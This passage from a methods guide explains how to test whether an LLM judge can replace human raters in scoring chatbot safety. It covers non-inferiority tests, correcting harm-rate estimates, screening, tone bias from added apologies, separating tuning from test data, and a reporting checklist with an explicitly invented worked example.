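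The middle row is the judge from the illustrative table. It narrowly fails, but it would just pass with a 90% interval, whose lower end would be −0.099. The result depends on the confidence level as well as the margin, so the team has to set both in advance. If the true difference is −0.05, the team would need about 560 replies for an 80% chance of passing with a 95% interval.

The margin should reflect the consequences of the judge's extra errors. A developer who only wants to compare chatbots may accept a drop of 0.10 in QWK, but for screening, the margin should instead limit the drop in sensitivity to serious cases. Passing is also weak evidence that the judge is good enough if the human ratings are inconsistent, as the safety ratings were in the Indonesian nutrition study.

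### Tests of whether a judge can replace a rater

Two published tests apply non-inferiority testing directly to judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents one that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters.

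Suppose three people rate a reply 2, 2 and 3, and the judge rates it 2. When the test leaves out the person who chose 3, the judge wins because it matches the other two exactly. When it leaves out someone who chose 2, the judge and that person tie, and the tie counts for both. The test computes the share of replies on which each of them wins or ties. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly above the person's share minus a margin. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

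Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.20 for experts, to allow for the cost of human ratings. For safety, this gives the judge the most leeway against experts, whose judgement matters most. If an expert won or tied on 90% of replies, a judge that did so on 75% would still be within the margin. They note that high-stakes uses can require a judge to beat more than half the raters. A safety team should also consider a smaller margin.

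Their results are another reason to test each dimension separately. On a dataset about chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, the six models tested, all now old, passed on sensitivity to the user but failed on the same four of the other nine aspects.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people rate different items. The test resamples the items and draws three human ratings for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The default margin for the loss in alpha is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). This allows a loss of 0.02 when the human alpha is 0.80 and 0.08 when it is 0.20. The judge passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of resamples.

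The 10% understates how much worse the judge can be, because one of the three pairs in each mixed group still consists of two humans. If chance disagreement stays the same, the group's disagreement rises by 10% when the judge disagrees with people about 15% more than they disagree with one another.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. In four other combinations, alpha was at least as high with the judge as without it, but the judge failed because the data left too much uncertainty. In the simulations, a judge that was better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

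On one of the datasets, the DICES chatbot safety conversations described earlier, four judges passed when the test pooled all the raters and each judge used its best prompt. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which means the data didn't establish non-inferiority in that group but doesn't prove those judges were worse.

The human alpha on DICES was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend their test. When alpha was below 0.10, judges that answered at random began to pass. Omar and colleagues also point out that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters. A team that uses such a test for safety should therefore also require a minimum serious-case sensitivity, regardless of how well the human raters agree.

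### Ranking chatbots

The invented judge could probably rank chatbots that differ clearly in safety, but it makes chatbots look more alike than they are because it underrates severe replies and slightly overrates harmless ones. Suppose one chatbot produces the mix of severities in the invented table and another produces the mostly harmless mix. Their mean gold labels are 0.675 and 0.15, and the judge's mean ratings would be 0.62 and 0.25. The judge ranks them correctly but shrinks the gap from 0.53 to 0.37. It could easily misorder two chatbots with nearly equal averages, especially if it is more lenient towards one chatbot's style.

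### Estimating a rate and correcting it

A team may want to know what share of a chatbot's replies are serious or severe. The share that the judge flags (rates 2 or higher) is the wrong answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of non-serious replies that it correctly leaves unflagged:

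- true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.675 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 10% of a chatbot's replies, the estimated share of serious or severe replies is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.675 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.625 = 8%. At that rate, 800 of 10,000 replies would be serious or severe, and the judge would flag 540 of them. It would also flag 460 of the other 9,200, for a total of 1,000 flags.

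The estimate is imprecise despite the 10,000 ratings. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. Rating more replies with the judge would hardly narrow it, because about 85% of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 160 gold-labelled replies. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to almost all the replies. A team therefore needs many gold-labelled harmless replies to estimate a rate, but serious ones to measure sensitivity.

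The correction assumes that the gold labels are right, that the rated replies represent the traffic of interest, and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that traffic as in the test sample. The last assumption can fail even if the judge hasn't changed. In the invented table, the judge flags 15% of minor replies but only 1.7% of harmless ones. The mostly harmless mix has fewer minor replies, so the judge's specificity there is 97.5%, and it flags 5% of all replies. If the correction uses the original specificity of 95%, it estimates the share of serious or severe replies as zero, although the true share is 4%.

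Comparing two chatbots is riskier still, since the judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction. A judge that guesses at random scores 0, and the invented judge scores 0.625. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse the comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected estimate ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

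Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot before applying the same correction to all of them. A more robust method starts with the share of replies that humans rated serious in a random sample of each chatbot's output. It then adjusts that share using the difference between the share the judge flags in the sample and the share it flags in all the output. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals from this method kept close to 95% coverage even when the judge was much better on one chatbot's answers than on the other's. The method requires gold labels for every chatbot.

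### Screening single replies

The judge misses too many serious replies to be used alone for blocking. It might work as a first filter if people read every reply it rates 1 or higher. They would then see 36 of the 40 serious or severe replies in the table, or 90%, with a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%. In the mostly harmless mix, they would read about 20% of all replies and see about 89% of the serious or severe ones. Missing one in ten may be acceptable in a weekly audit, but not in a service for people at risk of suicide.

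### When agreement doesn't carry over

A judge that passes on one sample may have relied on wording that happened to be more common in that sample's safe replies. *Safer or Luckier?* tested this by adding an apology to the start of chatbot replies and leaving the rest unchanged. Eleven judges, all older models, chose the safer reply from each pair or declared a tie.

When comparing a reply with a copy that added an apology, GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time, while Command R Plus almost always recognised a tie or split its choices evenly. The effect was much smaller when the replies came from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to all of one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, though that could still change which chatbot looks safer. Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably better at ignoring the apologies, so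 a good agreement score doesn't rule out this weakness.

The judges in that study compared pairs, but a team can run a similar test on ordinal ratings by adding an apology to copies of its serious and severe replies and having the judge rate both versions several times. If the apologetic copies get lower ratings, the judge is responding to tone. Invented citations and friendly closing lines are worth testing too.

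Judges can also agree more with each other without agreeing more with human raters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges apply a rubric, found the clauses the judges disagreed about most, and asked a language model to rewrite those clauses. They used no human ratings for this. On a set of news summaries rated from 1 to 5, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), while the judges' rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021).

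This null result is informative because the interval excludes any gain larger than about 0.02. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. On all three datasets, rewriting randomly chosen clauses gave slightly higher agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones, though those differences could be due to chance. A team that revises its rubric until several judges agree therefore still has to check the new version against human ratings.

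### Separate data for tuning and testing

Most teams try several prompts before settling on one. If they choose the prompt with the highest QWK and report that QWK, the reported value will be too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true QWK of 0.75, and the team tests them on the same 200 replies. If each prompt's score has a standard error of 0.044 and the scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the best of the ten will score about 0.79 on average.

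When Omar and colleagues counted a judge as passing if it passed with any of up to five prompting methods, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 of 201. Some prompts were better for some judges, but part of the increase may be due to luck, since more attempts also meant more chances to pass by luck.

The remedy is to tune the judge on one set of replies and test it once on another. All replies to a prompt, or all turns of a conversation, should go in the same set, and any examples in the judge's prompt should come from the tuning set. Han and Kim split their data this way, with 20% for tuning and 80% for testing, and didn't extract the human ratings for the test set until they had fixed their whole plan.

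If the team changes the prompt after seeing the test results, the test set becomes tuning data, and the new version has to be tested on fresh replies. It therefore makes sense to keep some gold-labelled replies in reserve.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a judge should give readers the following:

- the intended use, the acceptance rule and its margin, and whether the team fixed them before comparing any ratings
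- the judge's model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and the dates of the runs
- the number of human raters, their training, and the rule for turning their ratings into gold labels
- the source of the replies, the sampling method and any weights, the number of prompts, and how the team kept tuning and test data apart
- the full cross-table for each dimension, including items that the judge or a person didn't rate
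- the main agreement statistic with its weights, its interval and the unit of resampling
- the human reference in the same statistic, next to the judge's agreement with individual raters
- exact and within-one accuracy beside the best constant answers, and the offset, both overall and on severe replies
- serious-case sensitivity, false alarms and critical misses, as counts
- the variation between repeated runs
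- the kinds of replies, languages and users that the sample doesn't cover

The main text for the illustrative table could then read as follows. All the figures, including the human reference and the repeated runs, are invented.

> This example uses invented data. We tested whether the judge could screen chatbot replies for serious harm. Before comparing any ratings, we set two conditions. The 95% interval for the judge's QWK minus the human QWK had to lie above −0.10, and the judge had to find at least 90% of serious or severe replies. Three trained raters independently rated 200 replies, one per prompt, from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm), and we took the median as the gold label. We had not used these replies to tune the judge. Its QWK with the gold labels was 0.75 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.84, resampling replies). Its QWK with individual raters averaged 0.69, compared with 0.74 between raters,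 a difference of −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01). Exact accuracy was 73.0% (always answering 0: 60.0%) and within-one accuracy was 96.0% (always answering 1: 92.5%). The offset was −0.055 overall and −0.80 on severe replies. The judge found 27 of 40 serious or severe replies (67.5%, interval 52% to 80%), rated four of them harmless, and wrongly rated eight of the other 160 as serious or severe. QWK between its own repeated runs was 0.84. The judge met neither condition, so we will not use it to screen replies. We will use it only to compare chatbots with clearly different average ratings, after checking its errors on each one. The replies were in English and answered single questions, so these results may not apply to longer conversations or other languages.
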